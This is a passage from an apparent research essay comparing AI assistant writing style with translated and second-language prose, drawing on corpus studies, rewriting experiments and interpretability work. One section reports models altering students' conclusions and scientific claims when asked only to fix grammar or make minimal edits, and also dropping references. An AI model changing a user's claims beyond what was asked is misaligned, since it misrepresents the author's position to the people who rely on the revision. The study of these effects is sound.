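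In this example, training normalizes because the raters favour the wording that was already more common. Preference training can also make a rare wording common. If a wording starts with a probability of 0.01 and has the same reward advantage, its probability rises to about 0.36 when β is 0.25. If all wordings earn the same reward, their probabilities don't change.

The preference that Juzek and Ward measured seems too weak to explain their word counts by itself. In the usual model of paired choices, the reward advantage is the natural logarithm of the odds of being chosen, here log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. With β at 0.1, training would make the favoured version about 2.6 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. Raising the frequency of "nuanced" more than eightyfold would require a β of about 0.02, even if that word accounted for the whole abstract's advantage.

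Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences, or repeated rounds of training may have amplified a weak preference. Supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed. Juzek and Ward set it aside because it is not known to cause overuse, but their comparison doesn't separate its effects from those of preference training.

### "Not X but Y"

Assistants are notorious for denying one description to replace it with a grander one, as in "This isn't a bakery. It's a family." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies this as a form of epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves. Cicero used it against Catiline when he said that the man lived, then corrected himself to say that he even came into the Senate.

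Boggia counted "not X but Y" and similar constructions in texts written by people and by three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The prompts specified a genre but no rhetorical figure.

| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
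| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it about a sixth as often. The excess in speeches came from Sonnet and Opus, with rates of 37 and 46, while Haiku used the figure at the human rate. The models used it about 26 times as often in speeches as in informal answers, compared with almost twice as often for people. If the result holds, the models exaggerate this difference between registers, which is the opposite of levelling out.

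The evidence is thin. Boggia made seven comparisons, and neither of the two notable results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The human speeches include ones by Lincoln and Jefferson, so their age may explain some of the difference. The counting program may also distort the comparison. In a separate Italian test, 82% of the cases it found in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text. If the English program makes similar mistakes, the true human rates are lower than measured, so the models' excess in speeches is larger than it appears and their shortage in informal answers is smaller.

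Boggia suspects that the habit comes from promotional writing in the training data and raters' preference for confident phrasing, but without a base model for comparison, this remains a guess. When Boggia added one line asking the models to avoid the figure, their rate in Italian speeches fell from 39.6 to 10.9, below the human rate of about 14.

Boggia tried to remove the habit by training, and the results show that practice can depart far from the formula. DPO on 570 pairs in which the plainer wording was preferred raised the rate in Italian from 60.3 to 68.9. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut it from 75.4 to 1.7. Example answers can evidently affect style more than preferences do, at least with so little data.

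### Headings, bullets and dashes

Markdown, which is common on sites for programmers, is a way of marking headings, bullet points and bold type in plain text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base version produced 28 Markdown features and four em dashes in 8,186 words, while the tuned version produced five Markdown features and no em dashes in 9,241 words.

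Tuning therefore reduced both habits in this model, contrary to the common assumption that post-training fills answers with bullet points. In Freeburg's main experiment, the same tuned model used 1.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words, over three times its rate here, so counts from ten essays are not very stable. The higher rate is still well below the base version's 3.4.

Other companies' models use em dashes at very different rates. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and both Llama models used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate falls within the human range. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without Markdown, Opus 4.6's rate dropped to 0.2, but GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.1.

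Freeburg argues that the em dash is left over from Markdown, in which dashes mark boundaries, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. The wide differences between companies suggest that post-training matters. The evidence for the link to Markdown is much weaker because, as Freeburg admits, the account fits any result. Post-training can be said to have strengthened the habit if a model uses many dashes, or suppressed it if the model uses none.

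### Normalization or a new norm?

A habit counts as normalization only if it follows or exaggerates something that human writers in the register already do. "Not X but Y" in speeches qualifies, since human speakers use it often. Many of the overused academic words may also qualify, because overusing them exaggerates an existing trend. Juzek and Ward note that almost all of the words known to be overrepresented in AI text were already becoming more common before language models existed.

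Headings and bullet points in a short personal essay don't qualify, because they come from the norms of a different register, such as technical documentation. Em dashes look more like house style. Their frequency varies between companies, and it fell by a factor of seven from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. For a habit to be a norm in the usual sense, people must also expect it or adopt it. Boggia worries that people will start to write like the models, but doesn't measure whether they have.

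Whose norm assistants follow is partly a question of who rates their answers. Raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most of the criticism of words like "delve" has come from the Global North. Some commentators suspect that such words are more common in the raters' varieties of English, but follow-up work hasn't confirmed this. Raters might instead like these words because the raters are young, or because people who skim unfamiliar text take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality.

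Juzek and Ward's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because all the participants came from the Global South and did the same task. Showing the same 30 pairs to British or American readers would test the regional explanation, and giving some readers plenty of time would test the one about skimming.

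## Rewriting: a test with a visible source text

When a model edits a person's draft, the draft serves as a source text. Anyone can compare the two versions and check each change, as Øverås did with novels and their translations.

Both versions have the same subject and purpose, so a difference between them can't come from poorly matched collections of texts. Comparing the rewrite with the draft also shows whether the model spelled out something the draft implied, added something new or changed a claim.

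The test can't show how a model writes when it has no draft. "Polish this" is a request for changes, so the result partly reflects how the model interprets the request. A model that removes "cool" from a student's essay might still use the word in its own answers. Base models don't reliably follow such requests, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of post-training. Editing also constrains human writers, so the best comparison is with a person who revises the same draft.

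### Neutral essays without a draft

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues, includes one experiment without drafts and one with them. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five were randomly assigned to work without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those with access, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 used it heavily.

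GPT-4o then classified each essay's stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, which worked without AI. This increase is relative, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Light users gave ratings similar to the control group's.

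People were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. One published transcript shows the difficulty. The essay appears as an example of a neutral, balanced answer, even though the user had asked for the balanced thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model had suggested similar ideas just before that request. The middle position could therefore have come from the user, the model or both, and only a draft written beforehand could have settled the question.

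### Eighty-six essays, revised twice

The second experiment uses such drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions, labeled general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion. Each draft therefore has one revision by its author and several by models, like a novel with several translations.

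The team compared the versions using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, into an area of the plot that contained no human essays.

This looks like levelling out, although it again compares one model with many people. That mismatch can't easily explain why three models from different companies agreed. Embeddings also reflect style, so a shared direction doesn't necessarily mean a shared opinion.

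The models also used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, even under the "minimal" instruction. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%.

Fewer pronouns could indicate explicitation, if the models replaced "it" and "them" with nouns, or normalization, if they removed "I" and "you" as too informal. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a shift from personal experience to impersonal, academic prose, which supports normalization. But the students were writing for a local newspaper, where "I" is normal in an opinion piece, so the models seem to have applied the norms of another register.

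The extra adjectives and emotional language fit none of the labels unless the drafts already implied them. In general revisions, words with positive associations rose by 37 to 54% and words with negative associations by 24 to 38%. Determiners, such as "the" and "this", fell by 25 to 50%, which suggests compression.

The name "minimal edits" is misleading, however, because the prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", without telling them to limit their changes. The grammar instruction is a better test of light editing, but its effect depended heavily on whether the models also received the expert's comments. Without the comments, the three models moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding measure. With them, Gemini moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini by 0.042. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted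 with the instruction to fix the grammar.

On a second embedding measure, which has a different scale, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.051 when asked to fix the grammar and by 0.240 under the "minimal" instruction, both without comments. The request for a rewrite therefore produced nearly five times as much change as the request for corrections.

The models also kept less of the drafts' vocabulary than the students did. On a measure where zero means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 under the "minimal" instruction with comments. In Toury's terms, the models' revisions show strong standardization and little interference from the source. Interference appears when people revise model-written drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited such drafts to sound like themselves,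 and their texts moved towards their own style but remained closer to the model's.

### One essay, line by line

In one draft, a student argued that self-driving cars create more danger than they prevent. The table compares wording from that draft with GPT-5 mini's revision under the "minimal" instruction. Abdulhai and colleagues print both texts in full.

| Draft | GPT-5 mini | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
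| "is cool" | "sounds appealing" | normalization |
| "don't completely eliminate them" | "do not eliminate crashes" | explicitation ("crashes") and normalization ("do not") |
| "workers to scrap the old cars" | "disposal of old cars" | compression, since the workers disappear |
| a list that starts with Washington, D.C. | "States including", then the list | failed explicitation, since Washington, D.C., is not a state |
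| "they're proving" | "early results suggest" | weaker claim, with "early" added |
| "more of a hindrance to society than a help" | "serious trade-offs" | different conclusion |

None of these changes is clearly a simplification. The student kept all six original wordings when revising the essay after the expert's comments.

A translator could easily have made the first three changes, but the last would be a mistranslation because it drops the conclusion that self-driving cars do more harm than good. The essay still leans against them, since GPT-5 mini kept the recommendation to improve ordinary cars. The model also added "large-scale infrastructure changes" to the costs, though the draft mentions nothing similar.

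### Three thousand scientific paragraphs

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, by Filip Miletić and Neele Falk, compares drafts and rewrites on a larger scale. Miletić and Falk took 3,000 paragraphs, mostly from introductions, in language technology papers published in 2022. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve each paragraph using one of ten prompts, based on prompts that colleagues and students reported using for their own writing. To see whether the same changes had reached published work, they also compared 20,259 papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

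The table shows uses per million words.

| Wording | Original paragraphs | Rewritten paragraphs | Papers, 2020–2022 | Papers, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilize | 257 | 1,906 | 222 | 454 |
| use (verb) | 4,396 | 2,934 | 5,280 | 4,675 |
| additionally | 141 | 816 | 137 | 281 |
| also | 1,541 | 898 | 1,753 | 1,543 |
| thus | 488 | 99 | 451 | 364 |
| it is important to note | 10 | 72 | 7 | 22 |

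In the original paragraphs, "use" was 17 times as common as "utilize", but in the rewrites it was only 1.5 times as common. The model made academic prose more formal than academics do, which is normalization in the sense of exaggeration. Replacing a short, common word with a longer, rarer one is also the opposite of simplification.

"It is important to note" counts as explicitation if the paragraph already implied that the point was important. Otherwise, it is an addition. The fall in "thus" is harder to explain. The word is formal and states a logical link, so both normalization and explicitation should have preserved it. The model may have replaced it with other connectives, but the list of strongest changes doesn't show whether it did.

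The broader features also point in different directions:

- Vocabulary became less varied, which fits simplification, but words became longer and of a kind that people learn later in life, which doesn't.
- Adverbial clauses became more common. These can be explicit, as in "because the data were noisy", or compressed, as in "using noisy data", so the count alone doesn't reveal which kind increased.
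- Compounds became rarer. This could be explicitation, if the model unpacked phrases such as "translation quality estimation" into longer ones.
- Commas and proper nouns became more common and conjunctions less common, which fits none of the labels clearly.
- Brackets and dates became rarer, partly because the model often removed references. This is an omission, and it takes away information about where a claim comes from.

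The rewrites were no longer than the originals. The smallest rates in the word counts correspond to single occurrences, which implies that the originals contained about 490,000 words and the rewrites about 485,000. Any explicitation must therefore have been offset by cuts elsewhere. Length also depends on the request. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026), a model made texts 13% longer when asked to paraphrase them and 10% shorter when asked to simplify them.

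Miletić and Falk also asked 20 researchers in the field to compare 200 unlabeled pairs of originals and rewrites, with two people judging each pair. They judged the rewrites clearer, by 0.38 standard deviations, and more exciting, by 0.26. The preference was much smaller for authenticity (0.12) and for trustworthiness (0.10), where it could be due to chance.

Normalization may therefore help readers, at least in this genre. But Miletić and Falk chose the pairs by hand from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Some of the gain in clarity may also come from corrected English rather than the assistant's style. Five participants interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, even though the ratings as a whole favoured it.

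### Polishing compared with translation

If a rewrite resembles a translation, the two should have similar effects on the same text. Chen and Chen (2026) tested this in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* with short texts such as tweets, online comments and requests. They asked four models to polish each message and keep its meaning. As a control, they machine-translated the messages into German and back.

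People had already rated the originals for social signals such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Chen and Chen trained programs to estimate these ratings from the text, then checked how well the programs worked on the new versions. If the estimates match the human ratings as closely as they did for the originals, the new version has kept 100% of the signal. The table shows the range of these percentages across six signals.

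| Treatment | Original words or word pieces changed | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing by Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94–105% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 89–100% |
| Polishing by Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 42–101% |

The 42% figure is for toxicity. Llama also changed more of the text than the translation program did, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Across all the treatments, the toxicity signal fell by about 9.7 percentage points for every 10% of the text changed. At that rate, round-trip translation should have kept about 80% of the signal, but it kept at least 89%.

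Rewriting differs from translation in how it handles hostility. A translation program has no reason to make an insult more polite, but a model asked to "polish" a message does. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. This normalizes the wording, but it also removes the drunk and the insult. Models can tone down loaded wording even when nobody asks for polish. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, a model simplifying a sentence about Donald Trump replaced "infantilised diaper king" with a blander phrase about a childish king.

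The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence of levelling out. When Chen and Chen retrained their program on messages polished by Llama, it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. Much of the information was gone because messages that had differed in hostility had become nearly identical. However, the test used programs rather than human readers, and Qwen3-14B's results show that a model can polish a message without this loss.

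### When the claim changes

Changing "use" to "utilize" leaves a claim intact, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed the students' conclusions too, even when asked only to fix grammar. In one draft, the student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar revision reverses the comparison, so that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, but it keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready and removes the "perhaps".

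This is plainly an error, but the paper gives examples of changed conclusions without reporting how many there were. Writers also change their own conclusions when they revise. Another student ended a draft wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one, then argued in the revision that society shouldn't adopt them widely. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" revision kept the draft's milder position, so it changed the conclusion less than the student did.

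Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, counted the claims that models changed when revising text. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. Another model listed the claims in each original and judged whether and how the revision had changed them. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, meaning that the revision said the original claim was false or unproven. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

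Plain polishing had much less effect. The models added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained, and they weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of the claims. In a smaller test, GPT-6-astra retracted claims about as often when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers. Most of the changes to claims therefore came from the request to check them. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) is consistent with this. It tested everyday requests to rewrite academic claims, and human annotators found changes of meaning uncommon, though they disagreed about which claims had changed.

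A revision that changes a claim may also improve it. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements and most of the added qualifications were redundant. Liao and colleagues had given the model only a single paragraph, so it made these corrections without the rest of the evidence.

By the same standard, GPT-5 mini may have been right to replace "they're proving" with "early results suggest" in the sceptical essay, because the student cited no results. "Serious trade-offs" is harder to defend, because the student had set out to answer whether self-driving cars do more harm than good and had done so.

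## Constrained writing: is translation the right comparison?

A model that polishes a student's draft works from somebody else's text, as translators and copy editors do. People who write in a second language have no source text, but their prose differs from that of native speakers in some of the same ways that translations do. If Baker's features appear wherever writers work under constraints like these, translation is only one case among several, and assistants may resemble another more closely.

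### Writing under limits

István Lanstyák and Pál Heltai introduced this view in 2012 as "constrained communication". All communication has physical, cognitive and social limits, but they called it constrained only where at least one of these plays "a greater than average role". In *Translation and contact linguistics*, Lanstyák describes translators as bilinguals whose language shares the features of other bilinguals' language, though translators use it more consciously. The French speakers in Ontario whom Kolehmainen mentions fit this view well, since they avoid *chez* without translating anything.

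Haidee Kotze (formerly Kruger) and Bertus van Rooy tested the idea on English. In 2016, they compared British texts with translations from Afrikaans and with East African English, a second-language variety. In 2018, they compared 16 varieties across six registers. According to *The complex case of constrained communication* (Ivaska, Bernardini and Ferraresi, 2024), both studies found constrained English more formal and less "involved" in Biber's sense.

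Edited text is an especially useful comparison because editing doesn't require a second language. *Cognitive constraints in bilingual processing* (Tang, Huang and Cheung, 2025) cites a 2008 study by Ulrych and Murphy that found features of translated text in both edited and non-native language. If that holds generally, bilingualism can't be the only cause of these features.

Kotze (2022) sorted the constraints into five groups, which Chen, Li and Liu (2024) list in *Unraveling cognitive constraints in constrained languages* as language activation, modality and register, text production, proficiency, and task expertise. An assistant that answers an English question in English is fluent, has had plenty of practice and has no text to follow. By these criteria it is hardly constrained, unless other languages are active inside the network. It is more constrained when it rewrites a draft.

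Lanstyák and Heltai's definition is wide enough to include raters' preferences and length penalties. But a novelist with a strict publisher would then be constrained too, and few unconstrained texts would remain for comparison.

Second-language English could also influence assistants, without any translation, through the people who rate their answers. Some raters probably write a variety like the East African English that Kotze and van Rooy studied, and they might favor answers as formal as their own writing. This is unconfirmed, as is the suspicion that "delve" came from raters' English.

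### Native, second-language and translated English

Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues (2016), in *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts*, compared three kinds of English from the European Parliament: speeches by members from England, speeches in English by members from outside the UK and Ireland, and translations into English by native speakers. They cut the texts into passages of about 2,000 tokens, used 354 passages of each kind, and trained classifiers to tell any two kinds apart.

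| What the classifier counts | Native or second-language | Native or translated | Second-language or translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 98.7% | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Runs of three word classes | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Words at the start and end of sentences | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Words that link ideas, such as "because" | 85.6% | 87.1% | 82.1% |

The classifiers were generally less accurate at separating second-language from translated English than at separating the other pairs, which suggests that these two are the most alike. The differences are small, though, and the row for word classes contains a tie. A second test gives clearer evidence. A program that sorted unlabelled passages into two groups by their function words put second-language and translated English in one group and native English in the other.

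Rabinovich and colleagues then found that second-language speakers and translators both used a narrower vocabulary, fewer idioms, fewer pronouns and more phrases that link sentences than native speakers did. They used "moreover" four times as often as native speakers and "to conclude" almost six times as often. On most measures, the translations fell between native and second-language English. But linking phrases were most common in the translations, so explicitation may be somewhat stronger in translation than in second-language writing.

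Interference also occurs outside translation. A model trained on translations from Romance languages predicted the English of Romance-language speakers better (perplexity 8.43) than a model trained on translations from Germanic languages did (8.64). For the English of Germanic-language speakers, the two models barely differed (8.79 against 8.77).

Assistants' rewrites share some of these traits, such as fewer pronouns and more frequent use of "additionally". But GPT-3.5 mostly removed "thus" from scientific paragraphs, although the word was three times as common in the second-language and translated speeches as in the native ones.

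Chen and colleagues compared grammar in about 180,000 words each of native English, English translated from Chinese, and English written by Chinese reporters, all from newspapers and magazines.

| Measure | Native | Translated | Second-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 24.2 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| Dependent clauses, as a share of all clauses | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Complex noun phrases per clause | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
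| Coordinated phrases per clause | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On 11 of 14 measures, the translators and the reporters differed from native writers in the same direction, though they also differed from each other on eight. The extra noun phrases make this translated English noun-heavy, as assistants' prose is. In the comparison with Laviosa's translators, assistants' heavy use of nouns had seemed to count against the likeness.

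Chinese itself may be the reason, however. It favours coordination and puts modifiers before nouns, and both groups had Chinese in the background. An assistant answering an English question has no obvious Chinese influence. The newspapers' editors may also have imposed their own style.

### Where the shared traits run out

Ivaska, Ferraresi and Bernardini (2022), in *Syntactic properties of constrained English*, compared native English with second-language and translated English. To reduce the influence of any one language or register, they used two background languages (German and Italian) and three registers (argumentative writing, political speeches and tourism texts). In each of the 12 resulting comparisons, they counted the 1,000 most frequent grammatical pairings, such as a subject noun and its verb.

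Of these pairings, 419 set the constrained texts apart in at least one comparison, but only 15 did so in more than half. In argumentative and tourism texts, translators used more proper nouns than native writers, while second-language writers used fewer. The team also warns against generalising from European Parliament speeches, because they often differed from the other registers. That warning applies to the study by Rabinovich and colleagues and to the detectors that flagged assistants' German, because both relied on parliamentary speeches.

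Ivaska and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Finnish and Italian and found no effect of constraint that held across languages and registers. Second-language writers favoured verbs in English but nouns in Finnish. Translators were more consistent. In both languages, they levelled out the differences between registers, making noun-heavy registers less noun-heavy and verb-heavy registers less verb-heavy than native writers did.

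Other comparisons also separate translators from second-language writers. Kajzer-Wietrzny (2022), in *An intermodal approach to cohesion in constrained and unconstrained language*, found that non-native texts and mediated texts such as translations both depart from native use of cohesive devices, but in different ways. Tang and colleagues found the most variety in native texts and the least in translations, with second-language writing in between. They attribute the gap to the source text, which restricts the choice of words and structures only for translators.

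If working from an existing text causes that difference, an assistant's ordinary answers should look more like second-language writing, and its rewrites more like translations. To test this prediction, researchers could train one detector on translated English and another on second-language English, then run both on the same answers and rewrites.

### Objections to the terms

The linguist Juliane House went further than the supporters of constrained communication, arguing in *Beyond intervention* (2008) that there are no universals of translation. Universals of language also apply to translation, since translators use language, but that doesn't make them universals of translation. The other proposed universals depend on the language pair, the direction of translation and the genre. The results for Finnish and for tourism texts support this dependence.

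The best reply is to drop the word "universal" and keep the tendencies. House's argument refutes a law without exceptions, but Toury's laws were probabilistic from the start. A tendency can also be stronger in translation without being unique to it, as the linking phrases in the parliamentary speeches suggest. But the difference is then only one of degree, so finding such a tendency in assistant prose can't show that the model is doing something like translation.

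Jiménez-Crespo (2023), in *“Translationese” (and “post-editese”?) no more*, objects that machine translation researchers adopted these terms after many translation scholars had dropped them. From 2016 to 2023, 35 papers on machine translation had "translationese" in their titles, compared with 25 in translation studies. One complaint is that the word suggests bad writing and may harm the standing of translators. Another is that researchers generalise from one system, genre or language pair to all translation, even though machine output keeps changing. Jiménez-Crespo prefers neutral names such as "the language of MT".

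The first complaint has a good answer. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (Kunilovskaya, 2026) describes translationese as largely independent of quality, and suggests that a text with no trace of it may be closer to an adaptation than a translation. Readers outside the field will probably still take the term as an insult.

The second complaint is harder to answer, and it applies at least as strongly to assistants. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 differ greatly in their use of em dashes. Even with a neutral name, a finding about one of these models might not hold for the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating which model, register and human texts they compared.

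### Processing effort

One proposed explanation for translation-like wording, even if other writers share the tendency, is that it saves effort. A translator facing a difficult sentence could keep its structure and concentrate on getting the meaning right. Kunilovskaya tested this on professional translations and simultaneous interpretations of European Parliament debates, in both directions between English and German.

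A classifier used the grammar of each passage, usually a sentence or two, to estimate the probability that it was a translation. Kunilovskaya then tried to predict this probability from 22 measures of difficulty. Some describe the source text, such as how deeply its phrases and clauses are nested. Others describe the transfer between languages, such as the entropy of translation choices. A word that translators always render the same way has an entropy of 0 bits, while a word with four equally common renderings has an entropy of 2 bits and gives the translator a harder choice.

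In the first three rows of the table, a positive number means that harder passages look more like translations.

| | Written, English to German | Written, German to English | Interpreted, English to German | Interpreted, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with depth of nesting | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Correlation with entropy of translation choices | 0.32 | 0.22 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
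| Correlation with unpredictability of source words | −0.04 | −0.10 | not significant | 0.10 |
| Variance explained by combined measures | 21% | 10% | 16% | 10% |

Difficulty therefore explains at most a fifth of the variation. The true effect could be larger, because the classifiers were weak on such short passages. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 56 to 61, compared with about 50 for guessing.

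The effect of effort could also be smaller. A translator may produce nested German just by following a deeply nested English sentence, which would be interference without any extra effort. Longer passages also tend to have deeper nesting and more choices to make, so length may account for part of the link between effort and nesting.

The results for interpreters fit the theory least well. Interpreters work under the greatest time pressure, so Kunilovskaya expected difficulty to affect them most. Instead, their versions of harder passages looked less like translations on several measures. Kunilovskaya suggests that they can't reproduce a complicated structure in time, so they rephrase it in a form more common in the target language.

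A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no close equivalent of working in a hurry, as a translator might. The nearest equivalent of difficulty is uncertainty about the next word. If uncertainty affects models as effort is supposed to affect people, harder prompts should produce more translation-like text. This inference is shaky because even in people, effort sometimes has the opposite effect.

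Clark and colleagues' results hint at the opposite for assistants, whose prose was denser in coding sessions than in school essays, but those settings also differ in register. Researchers could run a cleaner test by giving a model easy and hard questions on the same subject, asking for answers of the same kind and length, and comparing the detector's scores. To study translation itself, they could apply Kunilovskaya's measures to translations of the same speeches by models.

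### Avoiding risk

Anthony Pym, a translation scholar, attributes much of translators' caution to their incentives. Clients notice a misunderstanding but seldom reward a bold phrase, so translators choose the safe wording. Kotze and Gert De Sutter used this idea of risk in 2018 to explain the use of the optional "that".

Suppose an idiom pleases nine readers out of ten and confuses the tenth. If pleasing a reader adds 1 point and confusing one subtracts c points, the idiom scores 0.9 − 0.1c per reader on average. A plain phrase that neither pleases nor confuses anyone scores 0, so the idiom is the better choice only if c is below 9. A translator who gets no credit for pleasing readers should never use it.

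The corpus evidence is consistent with this account, but also with others. Ivaska and colleagues found that constrained writers more often put a modifying phrase after a noun, as in "the roof of the pool" instead of "the pool roof". The longer form is more explicit and therefore safer. However, German and Italian rely more on nouns than English does, and the team couldn't rule out that these languages influenced the result.

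Preference training gives assistants a fairly close counterpart to these incentives, because it assigns a value to each answer. If raters penalize a confusing answer much more than they reward a lively one, training should favour plain, explicit wording, and a heavier penalty for confusion should make the prose more like translation. This too is an inference, and it depends on what is penalized, since Clark and colleagues' penalty on length had the opposite effect.

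Prompts can also raise the stakes of a writing task. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6-astra weakened many claims when asked for revisions that would survive peer review, though perhaps only because it was checking the claims. But a translator who avoids risk is supposed to make the wording safer without changing the claim.

### Following norms

Conformity is the explanation behind Toury's law of growing standardization. Chen and colleagues use conformity to explain the extra noun phrases in translated and second-language news, since formal written English favours them. It overlaps with risk avoidance because following a norm is usually safe. The two explanations differ when the norm is informal. In a text message, a writer who follows norms should use contractions and slang, while one who avoids risk should stay formal.

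Assistants learn norms from example answers and from raters, and preference training can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed choice. The effects should therefore be strongest in registers with firm norms. Nieth and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. Models generally varied less than people in registers such as academic writing, but more than people in conversation, where norms are loose. However, fiction also became more uniform, and the study did not measure how firm the norms were. The models' conversation was also less involved than real talk, which seems to reflect caution more than conformity to norms.

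Assistants also sometimes differ from translators in how they handle register. The translators studied by Ivaska and colleagues reduced the differences between registers, whereas the Claude models in Boggia's small study increased one such difference through their use of "not X but Y".

Writers can also follow an outdated norm. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that native English news has become more colloquial, and suggest that Chinese newspapers in English may have kept the older, more formal convention. An assistant could do the same if its training data reflect an older convention or its raters prefer one. Researchers could test this with dated newspaper archives by checking whether the assistant's news articles resemble native articles from a few decades ago more than current ones.

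## The internal source: is there something to translate from?

An assistant that answers an English question has no foreign text and no draft in front of it. If it is translating, it must translate from something inside the network. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The model represents content separately from its wording.
2. Later processing puts that content into words.
3. Post-training mainly changes this second step.
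4. The translation-like traits of assistant prose come from this step.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have gathered a fair amount of evidence for the first two, but the other two are harder to defend.

### Reading the middle layers as if they were output

A language model processes text in several dozen layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer updates that state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

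p = softmax(W · h)

where h is the state and W the matrix. The state has the same length in every layer, so nothing stops a researcher from applying W too early, halfway through the network. This trick is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total. With invented scores and a vocabulary of just three tokens, a model translating "flower" into Chinese might look like this:

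| | "flower" | 花 | "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a middle layer | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability in a middle layer | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Score in the last layer | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Probability in the last layer | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found much the same pattern in Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English. One of their prompts, which contained no English, listed French words with Chinese translations and ended with *fleur*, leaving the model to supply the Chinese. On such prompts, the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers gave no sensible word. English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words dominated only in the last ten.

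Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts, rather than that the model thinks in English and then translates. They measured how much of each internal state pointed in directions that affect the choice of the next token. On a scale where an actual token would typically score 100%, the middle layers scored about 20%, so most of the state held something other than a candidate word. They think the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English.

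Each of those prompts had a single correct word as its answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. Mandarin is the clearest case because it shares no spellings with English, whereas the Dutch word for "water" is also *water*.

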